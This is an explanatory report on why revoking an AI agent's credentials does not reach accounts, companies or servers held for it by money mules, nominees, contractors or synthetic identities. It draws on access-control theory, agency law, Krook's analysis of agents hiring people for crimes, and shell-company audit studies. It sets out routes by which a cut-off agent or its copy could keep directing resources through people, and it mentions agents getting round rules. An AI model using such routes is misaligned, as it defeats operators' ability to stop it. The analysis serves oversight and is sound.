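# Money mules, nominees and hired people: why revoking an AI agent's credentials leaves what others hold for it

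## How one party can control what is recorded in another's name

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is legally responsible for it. To use a service, the agent presents a credential, which is a key, token, password or card that gives its holder access. An operator who wants to cut the agent off from a service normally has the credential revoked, which means its issuer makes it stop working.

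Suppose an operator revokes every credential it gave its agent, so the agent can no longer log in to the operator's mail, cloud account or bank. Suppose also that a month earlier a woman in another city opened a bank account in her own name, and has been making payments from it on emailed instructions from the agent. Her bank never issued the agent any credentials, so her account stays open and the money stays in it. A company with a paid stand-in as director would also remain, as would a server that a freelancer rents on his own card. Revocation does matter, because an agent that has lost every channel can't send these people their next instruction. But anyone who can still reach them can use the account, the company and the server, and that might include another copy of the same agent.

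The holder of a resource is the person or company whose name is on the record, such as the customer in the bank's files, the director in the company register or the tenant of the server. The controller is whoever actually decides what happens to the resource. Usually the two are the same. When they differ, the holder is an intermediary, acting for the controller knowingly or not. Financial regulators also use the term "beneficial owner" for the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset. An AI agent can be a controller in the sense that it makes the decisions, but it can't be a beneficial owner, because it isn't a natural person. An investigator who follows the chain upward is therefore looking for a human being or an organisation, even if a model wrote every instruction.

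### Four arrangements

A money mule is a person whose bank account receives and passes on money for someone else. *Money Mules*, a leaflet from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), defines the term more broadly, as anyone who moves funds on another's behalf or at another's direction, whether by bank transfer, cash, prepaid card or cryptocurrency. The leaflet sorts mules by what they know. Unwitting mules believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs, sometimes after bank staff have explained them, and keep opening accounts. Complicit mules understand the scheme, and some advertise their services or recruit others. According to IC3, most witting mules started out unwitting. The date of a bank's first warning is therefore valuable to an investigator, because it is much harder for a mule to claim ignorance after that date.

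A mule normally has a recruiter, who may work for someone else. Ifrim (2026), an editor at the payments publication The Paypers, cites an international operation, EMMA 8, that identified 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters, or about 39 mules per recruiter. Mules can have very little discretion, supplying a name, a face and a signature while the controller makes the decisions. In a separate notice under the same title, IC3 describes mules whose handlers tell them which banks to visit, how many accounts to open and of what type, and how much to withdraw each time.

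A nominee appears as director, shareholder or account holder on behalf of another party, the nominator. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note from the financial regulator of the Caribbean island of Nevis, uses the definition from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under that definition, a nominator is a person, group or company that instructs a nominee, directly or indirectly, to act for it as director or shareholder. Unlike many mules, a nominee nearly always knows that somebody is behind the arrangement, and may do the work professionally for many clients at once. The resource also differs, since a company can open accounts, sign leases and hire staff in its own name. A single nominee can therefore put several further layers between a controller and the things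 it uses.

A worker hired for a task sells labour or physical presence, and any resource in the worker's name tends to be a by-product, such as a server rented for the job, a parcel at a home address or a login at a client's firm. Some of this work serves fraud directly. *Public Service Alert Money Mules*, from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG), describes couriers who collect cash or gold from victims, in some cases posing as police or bank officials. Ifrim describes reshipping jobs in which people receive packages and send them on. Such workers can be hard to distinguish from money mules. FDIC OIG reports that recruiters often approach job seekers with offers of remote work as a payments processor, and the bank regards a person who takes such a job as a mule even though she considers herself an employee. The useful test is whether other people's money passes through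 an account in her name, because the bank's records and the law on money laundering then apply to her, whatever her contract calls her.

A synthetic identity is an invented person, often built partly from real data, in whose name someone opens accounts. The US Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud* separates creating the identity from the fraud that follows, and lists frequent data breaches and the American use of Social Security numbers as a main identifier among the contributing conditions. The controller signs in a name that belongs to nobody, so there is no living holder, and strictly speaking no intermediary, who could lose their nerve, talk to the police or keep the money. There may also be no victim who sees a statement and complains, so a lender can mistake the loss for ordinary bad debt and write it off.

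| Arrangement | Who signs | Who knows | Whom the authorities can question or prosecute | Who can close the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money mule | The mule, as the bank's customer | The recruiter; the mule fully, partly or not at all | The mule; the recruiter, if messages or payments lead that far | The mule or the bank |
| Nominee | The nominee, as director, shareholder or account holder | Nominee and nominator; the registrar too, if they disclose it | The nominee; the nominator, once someone has identified them | The company's registrar or a court; a nominee who resigns leaves the company standing |
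| Hired worker | The worker, for whatever he rents, receives or logs in to | The worker knows the task, often not its purpose | The worker; the hirer, if the hirer is traceable | The worker, or the service he uses |
| Synthetic identity | The controller, under the invented name | The controller | Nobody under the recorded name; the controller, if traced | The controller, or the bank once it notices |

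An operator who had no part in setting up the arrangement does not appear in the last column, so revoking the agent's credentials does not affect what the holder keeps for it.

### Lawful and unlawful versions

Most arrangements like this are lawful, and a modern economy could hardly function without them. Employees carry company cards and administer company servers. Trustees hold legal title to property for others' benefit. Even the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns to abolish most forms of financial secrecy, accepts nominee directors in narrow cases, such as when an institutional investor has the right to appoint one board member. It asks that these directors be licensed and that the register show their nominee status, who nominated them, and the nominator's beneficial owners.

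Disclosure is much of what separates a proper nominee from an improper one. FATF's standard on company ownership, Recommendation 24, requires countries to prevent misuse of nominees, and one option is to make nominees declare their status and name their nominator. The British Virgin Islands has taken this approach. Since 2 January 2025, companies there have had to tell the registrar who a nominee shareholder acts for and when the relationship began or ended, according to Chambers' *Transparency, Licensing or Prohibition*, an article in a legal trade publication. Disclosure rules are vulnerable to false declarations. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* warns that companies sometimes deliberately file a nominee as the beneficial owner, and that registrars can struggle to show that the filing is wrong.

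A money mule's transfers are criminal because the money comes from crime, and her guilt depends on what she knew. Read literally, IC3's definition would also cover a bookkeeper who pays her employer's suppliers. IC3 and Ifrim both warn that even unwitting mules can be prosecuted. That is sound advice to the public, but it goes further than much of the law. The main US offences on IC3's list, including wire fraud and money laundering, require intent or knowledge, although a court may treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A bank can close an account without such proof, and IC3 lists damaged credit and trouble opening accounts in future among the consequences. Synthetic identities have no lawful counterpart like the bookkeeper, because the Federal Reserve's definition of the fraud includes the dishonest purpose.

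The fact that a person holds something for an AI agent proves very little. It is not unusual, for example, for a small firm's agent to draft the invoices while an employee pays them from the firm's account. It matters more whether the holder knows whom she acts for, whether the bank or registrar knows, and what the resource is for.

### Identity checks and revocation

Banks and other services check a customer's identity before and after opening an account, a process banks call KYC ("know your customer"). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for federal bodies and the firms that verify identities for them, divide the opening check into three steps. Resolution establishes which unique person the applicant claims to be. Validation confirms that the documents and details are genuine and accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person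 to whom those documents belong. The guidelines grade checks at three levels of rigour. The lowest aims to stop synthetic identities and automated mass enrolment; the highest requires a trained official to meet the applicant on site and record a biometric such as a fingerprint. A mule who applies with her own documents can pass truthfully at any level because she is who she claims to be, and none of the steps establishes who will direct the account afterwards. NIST also confines the word "person" to natural persons, so an AI agent cannot be the subject of the check, and the applicant must be presented as a human, whether real or invented.

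Banks are also supposed to identify the natural person for whom a company's nominee ultimately acts, as Nevis FSRC sets out, and they monitor transactions after an account opens. That monitoring has to catch customers who pass a verified account to somebody else. Biometric Update's *Mule fraud rises as banks struggle with post-onboarding identity checks* reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 fraud and compliance staff, of whom over eight in ten said that institutions detect mule activity after the event rather than prevent it. Incognia, the firm behind the survey, sells software for detecting such handovers, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Still, a verified account can change hands without triggering a fresh check, which makes late detection plausible.

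NIST's companion guidance on authenticators (the passwords, devices and keys with which people log in) defines revocation as removing the binding between an authenticator and an account. The account remains, and its owner can bind a new key to it. Software that acts for a user commonly relies on OAuth, a standard under which the user grants a program limited access and the program receives a token in place of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a server cancels such a token, and how it may also cancel the grant and the other tokens that came from it. Cancellation takes effect at once if services check with the issuing server every time a token is used. A self-contained token, which a service can accept without checking with the issuer, may keep working until it expires, so some issuers keep token lifetimes short.

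AI agents complicate this because many of them act as their user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that work through a user's browser and that outside services can't distinguish from the user. It recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated authority and the agent that exercises it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for non-transferable agent credentials with a defined scope and a time limit. Some designs in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, give the credentials to a custodian program instead of the agent. The custodian checks each request against the grant and carries out the operation itself. Another design, VERA, lets an issuer withdraw one link in a chain of delegation, but a shared agent stays reachable as long as an independent authorisation for it remains valid.

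In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase. The project is still taking comments, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI). Even a finished system for managing agents' keys would govern only the credentials that someone issues for the agent. A mule's online banking password is a credential between her and her bank. If she shares it with an agent, her bank can cancel it and she can change it, but the agent's operator can do neither.

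### Kinds of evidence

Legal and economic theory can explain why the party on record may not be the one in control, and when an intermediary will stay loyal to a controller, but not how often either happens. Field experiments, in which researchers approach company sellers, banks or possible mules, measure how real people respond to a request, usually a single request in a single setting. Market prices show what a borrowed name or an hour of someone's work costs, but an advertised price doesn't prove that the seller delivers. Bank and police records cover far more cases but omit whatever nobody detected. Court files are the best source on what intermediaries did once their controller lost access or went to prison, though they describe schemes that failed. None of these sources has to involve AI, so applying them to agents requires an argument that people treat instructions from a model much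 as they would treat a stranger's. Tests of AI models examine whether a model can obtain money, accounts and helpers at all, mostly under artificial conditions. Reported cases of agents dealing with real people are closest to the question, but they are few and unevenly documented. Evaluations of measures against holders can show whether closing accounts or exposing nominees reduces the supply of intermediaries or merely moves it elsewhere.

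## Theory: why revocation stops at the account holder

In the 1970s, computer scientists studying access control (the rules on who may use what in a shared system) worked out much of this problem for human users. Their argument has five steps when applied to an AI agent and a holder.

1. A registry is any list that determines who may use a resource, such as a bank's customer file, a company register or a server's table of logins. Whoever keeps the list can delete only the rights on it.
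2. The agent's right to use a resource and the holder's right to use it are separate entries, often in registries that different organisations keep.
3. Deleting the agent's entry leaves the holder's entry in place.
4. The holder can do whatever her own entry allows, including things that somebody else has asked her to do.
5. An agent that can still reach her, and whose requests she is willing to carry out, therefore still has the use of the resource.

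Steps 1 to 3 are bookkeeping and hard to dispute. The conclusion also depends on the holder cooperating and a channel staying open, so an operator who can prevent either can end the agent's access without touching the account.

### The same argument as a graph

*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) treated the subject formally, using what became known as the take-grant model. The model is a diagram of dots and arrows. Some dots are "subjects", which can act (users, running programs), and the rest are "objects", which can't (files, accounts). An arrow from one dot to another is labelled with the rights the first has over the second, such as read or write. The diagram can change in four ways. A subject with the "take" right over another dot can copy that dot's rights for itself. A subject with the "grant" right over another dot can pass its own rights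 to that dot. Any subject can also create a new dot or remove rights.

The remove rule is the one that matters for revocation. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines it so that a subject can delete labels only from its own outgoing arrows, which means nobody can remove a right that belongs to someone else. Real registries are less strict, since a hosting company can close a customer's account. But the hosting company has to do this, because the operator who issued the agent's key cannot.

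The take-grant model was appealing partly because a computer can determine, under its rules, whether a particular right could ever reach a particular user, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had proved that no algorithm can always determine this for access systems in general.

That answer covers only recorded rights. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, pointed out that people can get information without acquiring the right to it. In their example, Baker wants a file that only Charlie may read, and the two share a mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. They call this de facto access, as opposed to de jure access, because no list gives Baker a right to the file. They draw de facto access as a dashed arrow and stress that the system's own records do not include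 these arrows. They give four rules for adding a dashed "read" arrow, and swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives four more for dashed "write" arrows.

Two of those rules are enough for the case of a holder. Let A be an AI agent, M a mailbox, C a contractor, and X a server that C rents in her own name. A can write to M, C can read M, and C can write to X:

A → M ← C → X

Suppose A also had its own login to X, but someone revoked it, which removed the direct arrow from A to X.

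- A writes to M and C reads M, so A gains a dashed "write" arrow to C. In plain terms, it can tell her things.
- A can write to C and C can write to X, so A gains a dashed "write" arrow to X.

Neither step used the deleted arrow. If C also posts reports to the mailbox and A reads them, A can read the server's contents by the same route in reverse.

Bishop and Snyder prove exactly when such a path exists. Every link has to run in a usable direction and needs an active party to make the transfer, so a path can't contain two passive objects in a row. A bank account and a server are both passive, and neither passes anything to the other unaided. An investigator who finds that money from the account pays for the server should look for the person or program between them.

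A dashed arrow is also less useful than a solid one, because Baker depends on Charlie to make a complete and accurate copy and won't see later changes to the original. Similarly, an agent that works through a contractor has to rely on her reports of the server's state, and she may do the job late, badly or not at all.

The theorems assume that everyone cooperates perfectly, which Bishop and Snyder concede may be unrealistic. They suggest counting the people who would have to cooperate, because a large group is harder to enlist than a small one. Snyder calculated this number for transfers of recorded rights. Each active party covers the stretch of the diagram that it can reach with its own take and grant rights. The minimum number of participants is the smallest number of stretches that cover the whole path, plus one for each dot whose neighbours can only take from it or can only grant to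 it, because that party must also act. In one family of diagrams, the number grows with the length of the chain. The server case needs only the agent and one contractor, so the count offers little reassurance there. It offers more when a scheme needs a mule, a nominee and a courier to all cooperate.

Snyder also asked when someone can obtain a right that none of its owners grants, which he calls theft. Roughly, theft is possible when the thief can acquire the "take" right over an owner. Somebody could also dupe the owner into granting a different right that makes the theft possible. This fairly describes an unwitting money mule, whose controller doesn't need her banking password as long as she does what he asks.

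### Lists, proxies and forwarders

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, recast the distinction as one between permission and authority. Permission is what the system's records allow someone to do directly. Authority covers every effect that person can bring about, including effects through others. If Alice has permission to read a file and sends Bob copies, she is acting as his proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. They argue that the records alone can reliably show that Bob could never reach a file, or else show only that he might. Narrowing down what he might reach requires knowing how the people and programs between him and the file behave.

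They apply this to a proposal by Karger and Herbert, who wanted a security officer investigating an incident to have a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. Bob would be missing from the list if he reached the object through an intermediate program, even if Alice had put that program there as a sensible precaution. A bank's customer file has the same limitation. It correctly shows who may operate the account directly, but an investigator usually wants to know more.

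Miller and Shapiro also say that Alice can give Bob revocable access to something and later withdraw it, but she can't impose a policy that strips him of rights he already had, since that would violate his own security. Similarly, an operator can't revoke a server account that a contractor got from a hosting company.

An operator could forbid the agent to work through other people, but Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that bans of this kind fail, because even people who can't share a credential "can always proxy requests". Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edited for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, add that sharing and proxying both leave an audit trail that can't show who was responsible. They expect AI agents to make this worse, since agents have been known to get round rules to finish a task.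 Karp would rather state a preference against delegation, let people depart from it with a reason, and log the exceptions.

Karp's argument seems right for a company with honest staff. It is much less persuasive for a controller who wants to stay hidden, because it relies on most people wanting to follow the policy unless it stops them doing their jobs. Bans can still help even when someone can get round them. An agent that can't open a server account has to find a person who will open one and give her a reason to do it, and either step can fail.

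"Always" also needs a qualification, because a system can stop delegation altogether if it never connects the parties. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) shows that if no chain of connections leads from Alice to Bob, Alice and her associates can't pass him a right. A designer can arrange this inside one computer, and an operator could approximate it by restricting an agent to a fixed list of correspondents. That would be reasonable for an agent that only reconciles invoices, but a purchasing agent would be of little use if it couldn't write to new suppliers.

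Miller and colleagues also describe a form of revocation that reaches anyone with whom the recipient has shared access. Alice wants Bob to use Carol's services for a while, so she gives him access to a forwarder, a small program that relays his requests to Carol. Bob can share only the forwarder with Ted, so when Alice switches it off, both men lose access.

If the company rents the server and admits the contractor through the company's own gateway, closing the gateway shuts out the contractor and anyone she has let through it. But the contractor controls access if she rents the server and admits the company.

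Even a company's own delegations can be hard to revoke. In the online discussion *Question about a capability pattern*, Karp (2022) considers a department manager who leaves. The company has to revoke his permissions and every delegation he made, in case one went to a "sock puppet", a false identity under his control, and this may disrupt the whole department. Routing everything through a proxy doesn't obviously help, because he could have told the proxy to delegate to the sock puppet while he was manager.

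All of those delegations started from the company's permissions, and current standards work starts there too. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, aims to ensure that authority can only narrow as it passes from a person to an agent and from that agent to others. A contractor's agreement with her hosting company isn't a step in any such chain, because the operator had no rights to her server and so could not delegate any.

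### Title and authority in law

Contract law leads to much the same result. A bank's contract is with its customer. The balance in her account is a debt the bank owes her, and the bank acts on her instructions or those of people she has formally authorised. A hosting company's position is similar. The operator of an AI agent is not a party to either contract, so revoking the agent's key does not instruct the bank or the host to do anything. The operator may well have a good claim, for example for the return of unspent money, but it has to pursue that claim against the account holder. Unless a court makes an order, such as a freezing or forfeiture order, the bank can carry on serving its customer.

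An AI agent can't be a party to a contract. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on the legal news site JURIST, discusses RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents post tasks for people. It argues that when someone accepts a task, the contract has to belong to somebody, whether the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform.

When a company sets up its own purchasing agent and gives it a card, the company is the obvious candidate to be bound by the agent's contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that an individual and an automated program can form a contract. The company would also struggle to disown a hire by saying that nobody approved it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by someone who appears, because of the business's own conduct,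 to have authority to act for it. A contractor who receives an order from the company's mail domain and payment from its card has good reason to think she is dealing with the company. It is less certain how far courts will extend this doctrine to an AI agent that has plainly exceeded its instructions.

She may even be an employee. JURIST suggests that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the worker's case for employment status. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled them tightly, though courts in Amsterdam and France have since decided similar cases the other way. If a court found that she was an employee, the company would have to deal with her directly to end her employment, and could not do so just by cancelling a piece of software's password.

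An intermediary's authority may outlast the AI agent's. (Lawyers call the intermediary an "agent" and the party she acts for a "principal".) In common-law countries, her authority generally ends when the task is finished, an agreed term runs out, or either side calls it off. A withdrawal normally takes effect against her once she has notice of it. If an AI agent loses its mailbox and goes silent, the silence doesn't clearly notify her of a withdrawal, so she might reasonably keep the server running and later ask the company for her costs.

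Even a proper notice ends only her right to act for the company. She never needed the company's authority to be the hosting company's customer, so she remains one.

The JURIST commentary draws on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a company with no people left in it. It takes from him the principle that the law should judge an arrangement by who actually controls it rather than by the paperwork. Rules on beneficial ownership tend to do this already. The principle is sound for assigning blame after an investigation, but it helps less when an operator wants an account closed this afternoon, because the bank will ask whose account it is.

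### Innocent intermediaries and the responsibility gap

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines who is guilty when an AI agent hires people through labour platforms and the work turns out to be criminal. It deals mainly with English law and starts from the doctrine of the innocent agent, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without her knowledge. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. The law treats the innocent person as an instrument and assigns the guilt to whoever used her.

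When an AI agent organises a crime, there may be nobody behind it with a guilty mind. In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to make him lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online, who register a company and organise meetings. The user is horrified when he finds out. He didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, courts can't convict software, and the hired people may have had no idea. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by autonomous machines for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Even if the user cut the agent off within the hour, the company the hired people had registered would still exist.

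Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker are liable in each of five scenarios, including ones with a criminal user, an unidentified user and a team of agents. He finds the party clearly liable in one of the 20 cases and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

The count makes the gap look wider than his analysis does. Five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once per scenario, and existing law could never have convicted it. A sixth is the unidentified user, who is mainly a tracing problem, since a court could convict him if the police found him and proved his intent. The remaining gap is real but narrower. It covers cases where an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction in a way nobody foresaw, or where so many agents interact that no developer could have foreseen the outcome.

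In all five scenarios, the hired worker's liability depends on what she knew. Krook also observes that when the user can't be identified, the worker may be the only identifiable person in the case, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible. Investigators should be wary of this incentive, because her name on the record is weak evidence of guilt.

Under English law an accessory must know at least "the essential matters" of the offence, and Krook thinks a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may have the necessary guilty mind. This will often be hard to prove. Krook and JURIST both describe jobs broken into errands so ordinary that no single worker could guess the purpose. Splitting a job this way protects honest workers, but it also lets a worker who did suspect a crime plausibly claim ignorance.

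Krook would make users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for risks that have become common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty on workers to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. Under that duty, a worker who made no enquiries when an agent asked her to accept a huge transfer would be negligent. Liability would give potential mules a reason to ask questions, but it would put the heaviest burden on the person who knows least about the scheme. A duty to enquire seems easier to defend than strict liability, because a mule can at least comply with it.

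Krook models users' liability on the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does, regardless of fault. By analogy, a user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for what it did next. He admits that this wouldn't help much if misbehaviour is sporadic and the agent has no history of it.

He rejects punishing AI agents. A penalty on one instance achieves little because the user can open a new chat, and a penalty on the whole model falls on instances that did nothing wrong. Bucci and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. They argue that an agent that runs for minutes can never be the responsible party, and that its identifier is about as useful to a victim as the serial number of the car that hit her.

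### A worked example: the contractor's server

In a hypothetical case with no wrongdoing, a company that sells bicycle parts has an AI purchasing agent that buys what the business needs within a spending limit. Staff review its purchases every quarter. This would count as delegated autonomy, the third of the four levels in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

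The agent needs a server for a supplier catalogue and hires a contractor to set one up. She opens the account in her own name, as she does for all her small clients. The company sends her $3,000, which she deposits with the hosting provider. The provider charges $120 a month, in advance, on the first. On 31 March 2027 the company stops using the agent and revokes every credential it had given the agent, but nobody thinks to tell the contractor.

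The deposit covers 3,000 ÷ 120 = 25 monthly bills. The first falls due on 1 April 2027 and the last on 1 April 2029, so if the price doesn't change and nobody intervenes, the server runs until the end of April 2029.

| Item | Registry and name on record | Who can end it | What the revocation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mailbox | Company's mail system; the company | The company | Closes it to the agent; the contractor's messages may go unread |
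| Agent's payment card | Card issuer; the company | The company or the issuer | Blocks new payments; does not bring back the $3,000 |
| Agent's access to the freelance site | The site; the company | The company or the site | Prevents new job posts; leaves existing contracts alone |
| Contract with the contractor | Both sides' records; probably the company, and the contractor | Either side, by notice | Nothing |
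| Server account | Hosting company; the contractor | The contractor or the hosting company | Nothing |
| $3,000 deposit | Hosting company's ledger; the contractor | The contractor, if the terms allow a refund | Nothing; the balance falls by $120 a month |
| Login the contractor made for the agent | The server's own user list; the agent | The contractor, as administrator | Nothing, because the company did not issue it |
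| Server's key to the company's stock database | The company; the server | The company | Nothing, unless the company remembers to cancel this key too |

The agent's login to the server is easy to overlook when revoking the agent's credentials. The login is in the agent's own name, but the contractor issued it, and the company may not know it exists.

The server lasts 25 months because its hosting was prepaid. If the company had paid by card each month, cancelling the card would have stopped the next payment, and the server would have lasted only as long as the hosting company tolerated an unpaid bill. Because the account is in the contractor's name, the company can't cut the 25 months short by itself. Suppose that after four bills the contractor learns what has happened and closes the account. The server has used $480 by then, and any refund of the remaining $2,520 goes to her, as the hosting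 company's customer. The company has to ask her for it.

The outcome would also have been different if the server had needed an afternoon of her paid work every week, because she would have noticed the first unpaid invoice and probably stopped. Leftover arrangements that run on money already in place can last for years, but those that need continuing labour tend to end when the pay stops.

Mao and colleagues describe agents that control cryptocurrency wallets, stored-value accounts or delegated payment credentials, and a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, that includes spending limits and revocation for them. A lower limit might have prevented the $3,000 payment, but revoking the agent's right to spend doesn't retrieve money already on deposit in the contractor's name. If the agent directly controls the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no issuer who can cancel the key,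 so the operator would have to move the funds before someone else with a copy did.

The old mailbox may be the company's only record of the contractor, so deleting it along with the credentials could leave the company not knowing whom to call. Bucci and colleagues note that ordinary logs show who changed a permission but often not who asked for the change or why. Before deleting anything, an operator should go through the agent's messages and payments and list the people it dealt with.

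### Whether a stopped agent can direct anyone

A simple and strong objection is that a program that isn't running sends no emails. On this view, once the agent is gone, the contractor no longer holds anything for it, and the supposed danger is only a matter of cleanup.

In many cases that is correct. If the bicycle company's agent was one process on the company's own computer, and the company has shut that process down, only a forgotten server and at most $3,000 of wasted money remain. Like any forgotten server, it might become a security risk if nobody updates it.

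The objection, however, is about stopping the computation, not revoking credentials. Revocation makes particular keys useless, but the process that used them may keep running, and anything it obtained from other issuers, such as the contractor's login, may still work. Stopping the computation ends the process but leaves its keys valid, so anyone with a copy can still use them. An operator who wants an agent gone should therefore do both.

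The take-grant model has only the first operation, because its rules can delete arrows but not dots. If we add the second by hand and erase A from the earlier diagram, A's dashed arrow to the server disappears too, but C's own arrow to the server stays. Anyone else who can write to a mailbox that C reads, and whose requests she will follow, then gets a dashed arrow by the same two steps. Most people's inboxes accept mail from strangers, so access depends mainly on whose requests she will follow.

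The problem survives most directly if another copy of the agent is still running. An operator can stop the copies it knows about, but another department may have its own, or an outsider may have taken the agent's software and notes. The user of an open model may not need an account with a developer, as Krook points out, so there may be no provider to cut the copy off. The copy would still have to know that the contractor exists and persuade her that it speaks for the same client. If the company has closed the old mailbox, the request will come from an unfamiliar address, which gives her an obvious reason to call the company. She is far more likely to call if the company has already told her that the agent is gone.

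A successor usually causes no harm. The company gives a new purchasing agent the old mailbox and files, and the new agent finds the contractor and carries on with the catalogue, as most companies would want. But if the company dropped the first agent for misconduct, the files may contain the plan that got it dropped, and the new agent may treat that plan as work in progress. Starting the new agent with an empty mailbox avoids this, but the company then loses track of the holders unless a person has listed them first.

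Standing instructions run without an agent. The hosting company takes its $120, a scheduled program on the server runs every night, and a contractor who has agreed to renew a domain name each year renews it. Krook quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of abandoned agents to space junk, and the comparison fits these arrangements at least as well. They can't adapt, though, so a price rise, a changed password or an empty deposit will end them, with nobody on the controller's side to fix the problem.

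That leaves the holder who carries on by herself. She may do so out of conscientiousness, because no one has told her to stop. Or she may notice that she has a paid-up server and a client who no longer contacts her, and start using the server for her own purposes, which makes her its controller as well as its holder. Neither the graph nor the law of agency can predict which of these a given person will do, so court records are a better guide.

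## Field experiments with company sellers, banks and possible mules

The argument about holders depends on an agent being able to find one. Researchers have tested something close to this by approaching businesses and young people under a pretext and recording how they responded. Social scientists call this an audit study when the target is a business that believes it is dealing with an ordinary customer. No AI agent took part in these experiments, but the researchers used emails from strangers and phone advertisements, which an agent can also use.

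### Buying a company by email

Between 2007 and 2009 the political scientist Jason Sharman tried to buy shell companies that nobody could trace to him. Shell companies do no business of their own but can own property and hold bank accounts. He emailed 54 firms in 22 countries that set up companies, and said he wanted confidentiality and low taxes for an international consulting project. Of the 45 firms that gave a usable reply, 28 insisted on official identification, typically a certified copy of a passport. The other 17 asked for little more than a credit card and a postal address.

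Firms in rich countries were laxer than those in offshore centres (the small jurisdictions often called tax havens), contrary to their reputations. Thirteen of the 17 firms in rich countries, including all four American firms, offered a company without requiring identification, compared with four of the 28 in offshore centres.

Sharman also completed a few purchases. Buying an English company took him 45 minutes of form-filling, and the seller supplied a nominee director and a nominee secretary. A Nevada company came with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, so his name didn't appear in its incorporation papers. Such a buyer doesn't have to find someone to lend a name, because the seller includes a nominee in the price. *Signatures for Sale*, a later World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, examines how criminals can use such nominees to hide who controls a company.

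Bank accounts were harder to get. Of the 17 lax sellers, 12 required certified documents to open one. Sharman still opened an online account for the Nevada company at one of the five largest American banks, using an uncertified scan of his driving licence that showed an old address. This gave the bank his real name, which was not on the company's papers. He refused to forge anything, so his results don't show whether a forged document would have been accepted.

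Some of the services offered were withdrawn or did not work properly. A Wyoming seller offered to use its own employees' Social Security numbers to get a tax number for the company, but by the time Sharman tried to buy, Wyoming had changed its law and the service was no longer available. A bank that claimed to have a Somali licence opened accounts for him that accepted his deposits, but every attempt to transfer money out failed.

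The percentages are rough because they come from only 54 firms, four of them American. They may also make the industry look stricter than it is, because Sharman mostly approached firms that advertise, and he thought firms that rely on private referrals were probably laxer.

### Global Shell Games

Sharman then joined Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson in a much larger version, called Global Shell Games. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes both rounds. In 2010 and 2011 the team sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 company sellers in more than 170 jurisdictions. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the team asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to provide. If a reply didn't make clear which documents were needed, the team asked again. In 2020 and 2021 the team sent about 5,400 more emails.

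FATF's standards require that someone can trace a company to its real owner. The team therefore counted a seller as fully compliant if it demanded an authenticated copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted a plain copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification.

| Outcome, as a share of emails sent | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
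| Offer, authenticated ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, plain copy of ID required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, no ID required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.)

Among sellers that replied in the earlier round, 22% asked for no identification and about 26% would have accepted a plain copy. These two groups make up the 48% that failed to demand proper identification, as Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Only 8.7% of all emails led to an offer without ID, because most sellers never answered.

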